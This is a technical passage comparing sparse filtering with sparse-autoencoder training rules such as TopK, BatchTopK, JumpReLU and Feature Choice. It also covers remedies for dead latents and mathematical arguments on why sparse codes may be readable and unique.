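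Sparser features did not always give more accurate classification. In *Compute Less to Get More*, Lederer and Guadarrama (2014) trained sparse filtering on patches from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images, and measured classification accuracy during training. Accuracy peaked after about 20 iterations and then fell steadily, even though the optimiser was still reducing the objective. Stopping early raised accuracy from 57.7% to 62.5% with 243 features, and from 58.2% to 63.8% with 486. A dictionary of randomly chosen image patches still did better in similar tests, reaching up to 65.0% and 67.8%.

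Lederer and Guadarrama used a measure they call roundness to decide when to stop training. It is highest when the features are uncorrelated and have equal total squared activity, so it combines something like dispersal with a lack of correlation. Roundness peaked at about the same iteration as accuracy. Their classifier applied a different activation rule to the learned filters instead of using the normalised code, so the later decline in accuracy concerns the filters. They also doubted that the name "sparse filtering" fits, because the L1 sum in the objective does not obviously produce sparse features once the normalisations are written out.

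Other groups later used sparse filtering for iris recognition, electrical fault detection and terrain classification, according to *On the Use of Sparse Filtering for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2016). None of the experiments described here tested whether a person could say what a feature stood for. The edge-like filters are easy to recognise when drawn as images, but accuracy on STL-10 or TIMIT is weak evidence of readability, because a classifier can use features that no one understands.

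### Why the code does not collapse

The objective doesn't compare the code with the data. Zennaro and Chen point out that giving every input the same code, with a single active feature, would minimize the objective, but the code would contain no information about the input. Training can't assign codes directly, because it changes only the weights, and every code is computed from the data through steps 1 to 4. Zennaro and Chen argue that these steps preserve part of the data's geometry.

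Their starting point is that all inputs on one line through the origin get the same code. Compare an input x with a multiple of it, kx, and ignore the tiny constant ε:

```
                          x               k·x
linear map                Wx              k·Wx
absolute value            |Wx|            |k|·|Wx|
normalise each row        D|Wx|           |k|·D|Wx|
normalise each column     identical, because dividing by length removes |k|
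```

Here D divides each feature by the length of its row, which is the same for both inputs. An image patch and a copy with twice the contrast therefore have identical codes. Because k can be negative, a patch and its photographic negative also have identical codes once the patch's mean brightness has been subtracted.

Inputs that are nearly on one line get similar codes. Zennaro and Chen measure this with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two inputs and ignores their lengths. If two inputs have a small cosine distance, the straight-line distance between their codes is also small. In the published version of the proof, they add that the distance between the codes shrinks to zero as the angle does. This is what they mean by preserving cosine neighbourhoods.

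The theorem guarantees only that inputs at a small angle to each other have codes that are close together. Zennaro and Chen acknowledge that inputs at a large angle need not have codes that are far apart. This limits how much the theorem can explain, because a collapsed code, identical for every input, would also keep neighbours together.

The normalisation and the linear map together prevent the collapse. Complete collapse onto one feature is matrix B, which gets the worst score because row normalisation scales the silent features back up. The near-collapse in which ten features fire on just one of 100 inputs scores better, but it needs filters that give zero on the other 99. A linear filter gives zero only for inputs at right angles to it, so such a filter exists only if some direction is at right angles to all 99, which is unlikely when there are many more inputs than dimensions. The protection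 therefore comes partly from how limited the network is. Ngiam and colleagues suggested that the same objective could train multi-layer networks, but a more flexible network would be freer to find degenerate codes.

Zennaro and Chen (2019), in *Towards Further Understanding of Sparse Filtering via Information Bottleneck*, looked for direct evidence that the code keeps information. They trained sparse filtering on four artificial datasets with two to ten dimensions. During training, they estimated the mutual information between input and code (how much the code reveals about the input) and the entropy of the code (how varied it is). Both were higher at the end of training than at the start for all four datasets.

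This is modest support. The code is a fixed function of the input, so the two quantities are closely linked, and a rise in both does not count as two separate confirmations. The rise in entropy is also hard to reconcile with the earlier theoretical paper, which argued that greater sparsity lowers entropy. The datasets were also very small compared with images.

### When sparse filtering should fail

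At the global minimum of the objective, each input activates exactly one feature. Sparse filtering therefore sorts inputs into groups by direction, and each feature responds to inputs in a cone around a line through the origin. In practice, training can settle in a local minimum where an input activates several features, so Zennaro and Chen describe the method as soft clustering, in which an input can belong partly to several groups.

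Sparse filtering should therefore work well when the categories of interest differ in direction, and badly when they differ in distance from the origin or lie on opposite sides of it. Zennaro and Chen tested the bad case with three clusters of points centred at (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, −1). The first and last lie on one line through the origin, and sparse filtering gave them the same code. Soft k-means, which groups points by straight-line distance, kept all three apart. When each cluster covered a narrow range of angles but a wide range of distances, sparse filtering separated the clusters and soft k-means did not.

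Speech recordings of ten German actors, each expressing seven emotions, allowed a better test because they had labels for both emotion and speaker. Zennaro and Chen first classified each recording by its nearest neighbours, and found that straight-line distance worked better for emotions and cosine distance for speakers. They then compared sparse filtering with a Gaussian mixture model, a clustering method based on straight-line distance.

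For speakers, sparse filtering did better at every number of features tested, from 2 to 40. For emotions, the mixture model did better with up to about 15 features, and sparse filtering then caught up and did better with more. The prediction therefore held for speakers, but held for emotions only when there were few features. Zennaro and Chen think sparsity itself probably helped when there were more features. In a separate test on disguised images of house numbers, a dataset on which sparse filtering had done very well in a competition, cosine distance again gave the better nearest-neighbour results.

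The guarantee also depends on the absolute value in step 2. Zennaro and Chen show that it fails with a sigmoid, which squeezes values into the range from 0 to 1, or with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to nearly zero. With a ReLU, an input and its negative no longer share a code. In their simulations, both replacements separated points that belonged together and merged points that did not.

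Ngiam and colleagues trained a second layer of sparse filtering on the output of the first and found units that combined related edge detectors. But according to Zennaro and Chen, stacking layers had not led to any successful practical application by 2019.

### The same ratio in sparse autoencoders

Later work on autoencoders uses the L1/L2 ratio as a penalty, without sparse filtering's two normalisations. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) add it to TopK SAEs trained on the outputs of three image models. As in sparse filtering, they apply the ratio to columns, so the penalty favours activity concentrated on a few latents for each input. They calculate it before the TopK rule selects the latents to keep.

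The penalty made latents slightly more consistent in 16 of 18 combinations of model, dataset and k. The consistency score is the average similarity of the images that activate a latent, with more weight on strong activations. Gains ranged from almost nothing to 0.08, and most latents scored between 0.1 and 0.6. A different penalty, which acts only on the latents that TopK discards, usually improved the score more.

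The ratio also tended to increase the number of dead latents, in one case from 140 to 254 out of 8,192. Jacquier and colleagues had expected this kind of problem, because a latent that TopK never selects gets no signal from the reconstruction error to oppose a penalty that pushes it towards zero. They therefore applied the penalty only to latents that fired at least once in the current batch. Without this restriction, the number of dead latents rose much further, in one run from 45 to 801. Sparse filtering avoids the problem through its row normalisation, which scales a fading feature back up.

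The row-wise ratio in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* is also a training penalty, and it targets lifetime sparsity directly. A latent with constant activity would score badly without the learned offset, which can turn that constant into zero. But a row penalty has the opposite weakness to a column penalty. Matrix C, in which every feature fires on the same input, gets a perfect score on its rows, just as matrix B, with a single active feature in every column, gets one on its columns. In both kinds of autoencoder, the reconstruction error has to exclude these codes, since an input can't be rebuilt from a code that is the same for all the other inputs.

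## Other training methods and what each one constrains

Sparse filtering uses two normalisations to shape both the rows (units) and the columns (inputs) of the feature matrix. Most other methods constrain only one aspect of the matrix and leave the rest to the data. Some limit the number of active entries in each column, so that every input gets a sparse code. Others set how often each unit fires, which constrains the rows. Many recent methods limit only the total activity in the whole matrix. The average number of active units per input (the average L0) equals the sum of the units' firing frequencies (their densities), so fixing the average L0 also fixes the average density. The methods differ in how they let training divide the total activity among inputs and units.

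### Limits on each input

Sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced in the 1990s, describes each input x(i) as a weighted sum of dictionary directions. It looks for the dictionary D and the codes h(i) that minimise:

```
Σ_i [ ‖x(i) − D·h(i)‖²  +  λ · Σ_j S(h_j(i)) ]
```

S is a penalty that grows with the size of an entry, such as its absolute value, and the directions in D have a fixed length. Once the dictionary is fixed, the sum splits into a separate problem for each input, so the method solves for each column separately. The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty but doesn't fix the number of active entries, which varies. As Romero and colleagues point out, sparse coding does not specify what proportion of the outputs should be active at once. A related method, orthogonal matching pursuit, does set a limit, allowing each input at most k non-zero entries.

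K-means clustering is the extreme case of population sparsity, since each input activates only the unit for the nearest cluster centre. It does not constrain lifetime sparsity, because a cluster may hold half of the data or none of it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* why maximal sparsity is not a goal in itself. An autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct every input perfectly by activating a single latent dedicated to that input, but it would have no structure.

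In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) chose a number between these extremes. Their autoencoder computes all its hidden activities with a linear map and keeps only the k highest for each input. They wanted to test sparsity by itself, without the other ingredients of earlier methods. The features gave better classification than several standard alternatives on MNIST (handwritten digits) and NORB (object images).

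Gao and colleagues applied the same rule, now known as TopK, to language models:

```
z    = TopK( W_enc · (x − b_pre) )
loss = ‖x − x̂‖²
```

A TopK autoencoder keeps at most k latents active for each input, so k sets the L0 directly and the loss needs no sparsity term. At equal L0, TopK reconstructed activations better than a standard autoencoder with an L1 penalty, and its advantage grew with the number of latents. The largest SAE in these experiments had 16 million latents and was trained on activations from GPT-4.

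TopK can also be seen as a threshold set separately for each input, just below the kth largest value. The threshold is high for an input with many strong responses and low for one with only weak responses. But the rule allows the same k latents to be active on every input while the rest never activate.

### Limits on each unit

Early sparse autoencoders controlled the rows instead. As *Comparison of Training Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) describes, they add a penalty that pulls each hidden unit's average activation towards a common target. Sparse restricted Boltzmann machines work towards a similar target. The usual penalty for autoencoders is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the target ρ and the unit's actual average ρ̂_j:

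```
λ · Σ_j [ ρ · ln(ρ/ρ̂_j)  +  (1 − ρ) · ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂_j)) ]
```

With a target of 0.05, the penalty before multiplying by λ is zero for a unit that averages 0.05, 0.094 for one that averages 0.2, and 0.041 for one that averages 0.01. The penalty rises without limit as the average approaches zero, so it discourages dead units as well as overactive ones.

The weakness of this penalty is that it constrains a unit's average activation rather than how often the unit fires. Units in these networks usually have outputs between 0 and 1, so a unit that outputs 0.05 on every input meets a target of 0.05 exactly but has no lifetime sparsity. The penalty also doesn't constrain how many units are active on each input, as Romero and colleagues note.

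In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) replaced the KL penalty with a selection rule for practical reasons. They objected that the penalty works only for some targets, that a good λ is hard to find, and that the formula breaks down for units whose average activation can exceed 1. Under their rule, training keeps the largest k% of each unit's activations across a batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. With k = 5 and a batch of 100 inputs, each unit fires on at most five of them. Every unit also gets a training signal from every batch, which prevents dead units.

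To test the features, they trained a linear classifier on the digits in MNIST:

| Features | Error on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder trained with noise and dropout | 1.60% |
| k-sparse autoencoder | 1.35% |
| Winner-take-all, 2,000 units at 5% | 1.20% |
| Winner-take-all, two stages at 5% and 2% | 1.11% |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | 0.95% |

The gap between the k-sparse and winner-take-all autoencoders is 15 of the 10,000 test images. They also use different activation functions, so the gap is weak evidence that limiting rows works better than limiting columns.

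When k was large, the units learned small local marks too primitive to help with classification. A smaller k produced longer pen strokes and lower error. When k was too small, the features became too global and no longer divided a digit into parts. This makes sense given the link between lifetime and population sparsity. A lifetime limit of 5% on 2,000 units leaves an average of 100 active per image, and as that number falls, each active unit has to account for more of the image.

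The right firing rate depends on the number of units. Makhzani and Frey trained a convolutional version in which each filter scans the whole image and keeps only its strongest response. With no limit on how many images each filter could respond to, all 64 filters contributed to every digit and learned local marks. Limiting each filter to the 20% of images where it responded most strongly gave rarer and more useful features. At 5%, the filters fired too rarely and were too diverse to describe a digit by its parts. That rate had worked well with 2,000 units, but with 64 filters it leaves only about three active per image on average.

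Under a row rule, an image that isn't in any unit's top 5% has an empty code during training. The rule also has to rank activations across a batch, so it can't process one input at a time. Makhzani and Frey turn it off after training and use the ordinary activations, which may not be 5% sparse.

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) brought this kind of rule to language models. In a Feature Choice SAE, each latent fires on the m tokens in the batch that it responds to most strongly. If m is the same for every latent, this is the winner-take-all rule with a count instead of a percentage.

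### Limits on both

The algorithm with which Romero and colleagues beat sparse filtering on STL-10, called EPLS (Enforcing Population and Lifetime Sparsity), limits both columns and rows. It picks the one active output for each input as follows:

```
k    =  the output j with the largest  h_j − a_j
a_k  ←  a_k + F/N + ε
```

Here h_j is the network's response, a_j is the growing penalty on output j, F is the number of outputs, N is the number of training inputs and ε is a small constant. After N/F wins, an output's penalty has grown by slightly more than 1. Responses lie between 0 and 1, so that output can no longer beat one that has not yet won, however strong its response. This keeps the number of wins equal across outputs.

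Finding the target closest to the network's actual responses is an assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs. The standard exact algorithm is too slow for large datasets, so EPLS computes an approximate answer in a single pass.

Romero and colleagues used 1,600 outputs, so the target activates each output for only one input in 1,600, or 0.06%. If a fifth of image patches contain a vertical edge, no single output can represent "vertical edge", and about 320 outputs would have to cover those patches between them. However, the trained network's responses only approximate this target.

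### Limits on the total

The first SAEs for language models used an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of all activations to the reconstruction error. The penalty weights activity equally everywhere in the matrix and doesn't set the number of active latents on an input or the firing rate of any latent. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this penalty, as 0.01 times the mean activation of 8,192 latents.

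L1 is an imperfect substitute for counting active latents, because it gives one latent at 10 the same penalty as ten latents at 1. It also shrinks activations. If one latent has to reproduce a component of strength a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a component of strength 1 comes out as 0.8, and anything below 0.2 becomes zero. A network could also reduce the penalty without changing its reconstruction by making its activations ten times smaller and its dictionary directions ten times longer, so researchers usually fix the length of the directions.

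JumpReLU SAEs avoid shrinkage by separating the decision to fire from the strength of firing. Each latent j has its own learned threshold θ_j:

```
f_j   =  z_j  if z_j > θ_j,  otherwise 0
loss  =  ‖x − x̂‖²  +  λ · L0
```

The L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for every active entry, whatever its size. Moving a threshold slightly usually leaves the number of active entries unchanged, so the L0 term gives ordinary training no useful gradient. JumpReLU training works around this by treating the jump at the threshold as a narrow slope when computing gradients.

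In this form, λ affects L0 only indirectly, so reaching a particular L0 takes trial and error. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) instead penalise the squared distance between L0 and a target. They write the penalty for a single input, and applied that way it also limits the columns. If the target is 100, and half of the inputs activate 50 latents while the other half activate 150, the average L0 meets the target but every input is still penalised.

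BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents in a batch. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k largest activations across the whole batch (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). The average L0 is then exactly k, but individual inputs can have more or fewer active latents. Ayonrinde independently developed nearly the same method and called it Mutual Choice.

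*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK mathematically. A constraint on sparsity is equivalent to a penalty on activity that is just large enough to meet the constraint. TopK has a separate penalty for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch and so keeps the strongest activations wherever in the batch they occur.

Bussmann and colleagues found that some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the inputs with very few active latents were the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. With an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did. Compared with JumpReLU on Gemma, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at every k tested, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at k = 16. Bussmann and colleagues did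 not test whether people could interpret the latents.

When a rule ranks activations across a whole batch, an input's code depends on the other inputs in the batch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the usual solution, which is to replace the ranking with a single global threshold after training. Bussmann and colleagues set this threshold to the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. On new data, the average L0 is then only approximately k.

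### One budget under three rules

A small example shows how much the choice of rule matters. The matrix below gives the responses of six latents to three inputs before any selection. Both rules allow six firings in total, two per input for TopK (k = 2) and one per latent for Feature Choice (m = 1).

```
       x1   x2   x3
f1     95   90   30
f2     80   60   20
f3     75   15   10
f4     70   25    5
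f5     40   45   12
f6      8    6   22
```

The three rules keep different entries:

```
TopK                 Feature Choice       BatchTopK

     x1  x2  x3           x1  x2  x3           x1  x2  x3
f1   95  90  30      f1   95   .   .      f1   95  90   .
f2   80  60   .      f2   80   .   .      f2   80  60   .
f3    .   .   .      f3   75   .   .      f3   75   .   .
f4    .   .   .      f4   70   .   .      f4   70   .   .
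f5    .   .   .      f5    .  45   .      f5    .   .   .
f6    .   .  22      f6    .   .  22      f6    .   .   .
```

| Rule | Active latents on x1, x2, x3 | Silent latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2, 2, 2 | f3, f4, f5 |
| Feature Choice | 4, 1, 1 | none |
| BatchTopK | 4, 2, 0 | f5, f6 |

All three methods have an average L0 of 2 and a mean density of one third. TopK keeps two latents for each input, and half of the latents never fire. It discards f3's response of 75 to x1 because two other latents respond more strongly, yet keeps a response of 22 to x3. Feature Choice makes every latent fire, but discards f1's response of 90 to x2, the second largest number in the matrix. BatchTopK keeps the six largest numbers, which gives x1 four latents and x3 none, so the SAE can reconstruct x3 only from its fixed bias.

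TopK, BatchTopK and Feature Choice all assume that a larger activation matters more, which Ayonrinde calls the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. This assumption could fail if latents have different natural scales. In the example, an activation of 22 is weak for f1 but by far the strongest for f6. BatchTopK compares the activations of f1 and f6 directly and drops f6. JumpReLU could keep f6 by giving it a threshold of 20 and f1 a threshold of 50.

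Latents that don't fire get no signal from the reconstruction error, while those that do fire improve and become more likely to fire again. A single batch without firing doesn't make a latent dead, but over many batches this feedback can leave a large part of a dictionary dead.

### Remedies for dead and dense latents

TopK, BatchTopK and the L1 penalty do not constrain the rows, so researchers add other methods to keep latents alive. The oldest one for SAEs is resampling, which gives dead latents new weights during training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) uses it with BatchTopK on a network that generates molecules. Every tenth epoch, starting at epoch 20, the training procedure replaces latents that did not fire in the previous epoch, up to 2% of the dictionary at a time. Resampling is not always enough. According to Ayonrinde, 64.7% of the 34 million latents in an Anthropic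 SAE were dead despite resampling.

Gao and colleagues instead give dead latents something to learn. Their auxiliary loss, AuxK, works as follows:

1. Mark a latent as dead if it has not fired for about 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error e = x − x̂ that the live latents leave behind.
3. Reconstruct e from the dead latents with the largest responses, typically 512 of them.
4. Add the squared error of this second reconstruction to the main loss, with a weight of about 1/32.

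This trains dead latents to represent whatever the live ones miss and adds about 10% to the computation. Gao and colleagues also initialize each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its dictionary entry. In their tests on GPT-2 Small, up to 90% of latents died without either measure, while 7% were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4, which used both.

AuxK doesn't set a firing rate, though. A latent that fires once in nine million tokens counts as alive by this definition, so AuxK does not act on it. Ayonrinde extends the loss to "dying features", which are latents in the least active quarter of the dictionary that also fire less than 60% as often as a fitted curve predicts for their rank. His version trains them before they stop firing altogether.

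Latents can also fire too often. McDougall and colleagues add a penalty that targets high-frequency latents. The approximation that makes L0 trainable also works for density, because both are computed by counting nonzero activations. With a strong version of the penalty, no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens. This result alone is weak evidence about the model, because the penalty would also suppress a latent for a property that really does occur on more than 10% of tokens.

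Matryoshka SAEs influence firing rates less directly. They train nested groups of latents, and each group must reconstruct the input using only its own latents. The smallest group has the fewest latents for this, which favours common properties. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, which announced a set of these SAEs, predicts that the most frequent concepts will be in the first 128 latents and the next most frequent in the following 384. McDougall and colleagues also trained their SAEs this way.

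### From equal use to skewed targets

Equal firing rates prevent dead units. If all latents are about equally informative, a firing also provides the most information about the input when every latent is equally likely to fire. In 2014, Romero and colleagues described a consensus that the outputs of a sparse code should have similar statistics.

Equal quotas damage both common and rare features, because the properties of text are not equally common. Ayonrinde's batches had 1,536 tokens and a mean density of 0.8%, which gives each latent a quota of about 12 tokens. If "the" makes up 5% of the tokens, or 77 of them, a latent for "the" would have to fail to fire on 65. A latent for a city that the batch mentions once would have to fire on 11 unrelated tokens.

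Ayonrinde replaced them with quotas that follow a Zipf curve, the pattern in which a few words account for much of a text and most words are rare:

```
quota of the i-th most active latent  ∝  1/(i + β)
```

He based the curve's shape on the firing rates of existing SAEs, with β at about 6.8 for GPT-2 Small. At that value, the most active latent fires about 130 times as often as the thousandth. The skewed quotas did more than 10% better than equal ones on a measure of how well the language model performs when the reconstruction replaces its own activations.

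That is good evidence against equal quotas, but weaker evidence for this particular curve. Ayonrinde's recipe first trains an SAE with Mutual Choice and then imposes Feature Choice. If the equal quotas were imposed at the same stage, they had to undo a skewed distribution the SAE had already learned, while the Zipf quotas mostly preserved it.

Ayonrinde also reports no dead latents in Feature Choice SAEs of up to 34 million latents. The rule makes latents fire, so this result does not show that each one represents something useful. Quotas require large batches. For 34 million latents to each fire at least once per batch with an average L0 of 100, the batch needs 340,000 tokens. Ayonrinde accepts the weaker condition that each latent should fire every few batches.

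In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) set target firing rates and meet them by adjusting each latent's bias, the constant that the encoder adds to its response. This doesn't require ranking a batch. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) explains why the bias is the natural control. If a latent's response averages zero before the bias is added, it would fire on roughly half of all inputs with no bias. A negative bias makes it sparse by keeping it below its firing threshold on most inputs.

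In Chen and colleagues' method, ordinary training on reconstruction error adjusts the weights but not the biases. Every 50 steps, a separate rule updates the biases:

```
if firing rate > target:     b  ←  max( b − γ₋ · r,  −1 )
if firing rate < 0.000001:   b  ←  min( b + γ₊ · r̄,   0 )
otherwise:                   b stays the same
```

Here r is the latent's largest recent response, r̄ is the average of these maxima over its group, and γ₋ and γ₊ are small step sizes. The latents form ten equal groups, with targets that fall by a constant ratio from 10% to 0.1%, so that some groups can learn common features and others rare ones. A few latents exceed even the highest target because the bias can't go below −1. Chen and colleagues allow this on purpose, for features that are very common.

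Although these numbers are called targets, they act as ceilings. A latent with a target of 10% that fires on 0.01% of tokens gets no adjustment. The reported results suggest that most latents fire far less often than their targets allow. If all of the SAE's latents, about 66,000 of them, met their targets, its average L0 would be about 1,600. But the method's reconstruction error and sparsity were close to those of TopK, and the TopK SAE with a matching error had k = 300.

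Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The method balanced sparsity against reconstruction about as well as TopK, and clearly better than an L1 penalty. It also did consistently better than a version with one target for all latents, which supports Ayonrinde's finding using a different method. Lowering the highest target to 5% increased the reconstruction error, probably because frequent features no longer had suitable latents.

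Chen and colleagues also trained each SAE three times from different random starting points to test whether the same latents reappeared. Their bias adaptation method was more consistent than TopK, but less consistent than L1 in three of four comparisons. They prove that bias adaptation recovers the true features under certain assumptions about the data, but the proof covers only the version with a single target, not the grouped version that worked better in practice.

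### Rules in current releases

The large public collections of SAEs still control columns or totals. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, list the activation rules of five of them. LlamaScope and Qwen-Scope have TopK, while Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and He and colleagues' own Qwen3-Instruct SAE have JumpReLU. The Qwen Team describes its collection in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The three releases from 2025 and 2026 have these settings:

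| Release | Activation rule | Active latents per input | Added control of rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | JumpReLU | target of 10 to 150 | penalty on high-frequency latents |
| Qwen-Scope | TopK | k of 50 or 100 | auxiliary loss for dead latents |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | JumpReLU | target of 80 or 160 | none described |

None of the three methods sets a target firing rate for each latent. Where they do control firing rates, they act only at the extremes. Gemma Scope 2 discourages very frequent firing, and Qwen-Scope revives latents that have stopped firing, which left almost all its SAEs with a negligible number of dead latents.

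The mean density is still L0 divided by the dictionary size, and it varies widely. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents. With 16,000 latents and an L0 of 150, the mean density is about 0.9%. With a million latents and an L0 of 10, it is about 0.001%, so the average latent fires roughly once in 100,000 tokens.

BatchTopK appears in smaller studies. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains every SAE with it and switches to a fixed threshold after training. The study of molecule generation also trains with BatchTopK, using k = 64 and 1,024 latents, which gives a mean density of 6.25%. That is at least ten times the mean density of most public releases and not far below the 10% at which a latent counts as dense.

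## Mathematical reasons to expect sparse features to be readable

Current training methods keep codes sparse, but a sparse latent could still fire on inputs that have nothing in common. Three mathematical arguments give some reason to expect sparse latents to be readable. The first is based on how much a person would have to read. The second is that sparsity can pick out a single dictionary from the many that fit the data equally well. The third is that the best explanation is the shortest one, and sparsity is a rough guide to length. The arguments rest on different assumptions, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

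### Reading cost

Population sparsity reduces the number of explanations a person has to read to see how an SAE describes a token. If an SAE has 16,384 latents, each with a written explanation, and an L0 of 64, the person has to read 64 explanations for one token. If half of the latents were active, they would have to read 8,192.

Lifetime sparsity makes latents easier to explain. Researchers usually explain a latent by collecting inputs on which it fires and looking for what they share. A latent with a density of 0.1% fires on 1,000 tokens in a million, which may all concern one topic. A latent with a density of 50% fires on 500,000, and a few dozen examples reveal little about a set that large unless it follows a very simple rule.

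Both savings depend on each input containing few of the concepts found in the whole dataset. Ngiam and colleagues argued that this holds for objects in images, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it holds for sentences too. If this is true, a code can be sparse without leaving out much of the input.

When a latent with density p fires, it conveys log2(1/p) bits of information, and each bit halves the set of inputs the reader still has to consider.

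| Density | Firings per million inputs | Bits from one firing | Average bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.01 |

The last column averages over inputs where the latent fires and inputs where it is silent. By that measure, the dense latent is more informative. The rare latent's advantage is that nearly all its information comes from firing, so a reader can skip it when it is silent. In the SAE above, if every latent had the mean density of 1/256 and fired independently, the 64 firings would carry 512 bits and the 16,320 silences only about 92. At a density of 0.5, silence is as informative as firing, so a reader couldn't skip any latents.

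The argument also assumes that a person can read latents one at a time. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) calls this independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several latents together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. If it fails, the reader has to consider combinations, and 64 active latents already form 2,016 pairs. An SAE's decoder adds up its directions, but their meanings need not add up the same way. For the phrase "not good", the explanations "negation" and "praise" could both be accurate and still leave out that the phrase is a criticism.

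The bit count, like the measures of sparsity, does not depend on what the inputs have in common, so a latent that fires at random scores as well as a meaningful one.

### The rotation argument

A code that reconstructs its inputs well is usually one of many that do. If D is the dictionary, h is the code and R is any rotation, then:

```
x  =  D · h  =  (D · R) · (R⁻¹ · h)
```

The rotated dictionary D·R, with the code rotated to match, gives exactly the same reconstruction as D. Low reconstruction error alone is therefore no reason to prefer one dictionary to the other, or to expect a single latent to mean anything.

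A two-dimensional example shows how sparsity changes this. The original directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the rotated ones are those directions turned by 45 degrees.

| Input | Code with the original directions | Code with the rotated directions |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2, 0 | 1.41, −1.41 |
| (0, 3) | 0, 3 | 2.12, 2.12 |
| (2, 1) | 2, 1 | 2.12, −0.71 |

The original and rotated dictionaries both reconstruct all three inputs perfectly. The original needs one active unit on each of the first two inputs, where the rotated one needs two, and both need two on the third. Sparsity therefore favours the original dictionary if the features usually fire one at a time, but counting active units can't distinguish the dictionaries if both features fire on every input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives this as the intuitive reason a sparsity penalty can turn an arbitrary set of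 directions into candidate features.

Rotated codes are possible even though SAE activations can't be negative, because a second latent with the opposite direction has the same effect as a negative value. Trained dictionaries often contain such opposite pairs, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026).

Some ambiguity always remains because the order and scale of the latents are arbitrary. For example, doubling a direction and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Zhao adds that reconstruction cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. Sparsity makes this case worse. If the two original features always fired with equal strength, every input would lie on the diagonal, where one rotated direction is enough and the original dictionary needs two. The sparser dictionary would therefore merge the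 features.

### When a sparse code is unique

The two-dimensional example has as many directions as dimensions. Under superposition there are more directions than dimensions, so one input can have several codes even when the dictionary is fixed. Suppose we add a third direction, (0.71, 0.71), to the original two. The input (2, 1) is then either 2 times the first plus 1 times the second, or 1 times the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both codes have two active units, so we can't use sparsity to choose between them.

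Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, give the classical condition under which an input has at most one code with k or fewer active units. The condition is that every set of 2k directions in the dictionary is linearly independent, meaning that none of them can be built from the others. Their short proof supposes that two such codes reconstruct the same input. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. Because those directions are linearly independent, all the coefficients must be zero, so the two codes are the same.

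A dictionary's spark is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, so the condition is that k is less than half the spark. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so the example has a spark of 3, which guarantees uniqueness only when one unit is active.

The condition allows many active units when the directions are random. In n dimensions, any n random directions are linearly independent with probability 1, so every code with up to n/2 active units is unique. In a space of 768 dimensions that is 384 units, far more than SAEs use. However, computing the spark of a given dictionary means searching through combinations of its directions, which is infeasible for a large dictionary. The theorem also applies only when reconstructions are exactly equal, and two quite different codes may give reconstructions that differ by less than the SAE's own error.

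A cruder test uses the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two different directions. Donoho and Elad proved a lower limit on the spark, which *New results on sparse representations in unions of orthonormal bases* (2024) restates, and *Sparse Approximation, List Decoding, and Uncertainty Principles* (2014) gives the bound on k that follows:

```
spark  ≥  1 + 1/μ
the code is unique if  k  <  (1 + 1/μ) / 2
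```

At μ = 0.15 the limit is 3.8, so the bound covers three active features. This value of μ is realistic. *SynthSAEBench* places 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions, where each feature's largest overlap with another averages about 0.15, roughly the level it estimates for a billion features in Gemma 2 2B. The coherence is the largest overlap between any two features, so it is at least as high as this average, and three is if anything too many. Yet an average of 34 of these features are active at once. Covering 34 would require a coherence below 1/67, or about 0.015.

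No choice of directions could achieve that. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) points out that in n dimensions the coherence test can never cover more than about √n active features, because the Welch bound limits how close to perpendicular a large set of directions can be. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the test can cover at most 14 active features.

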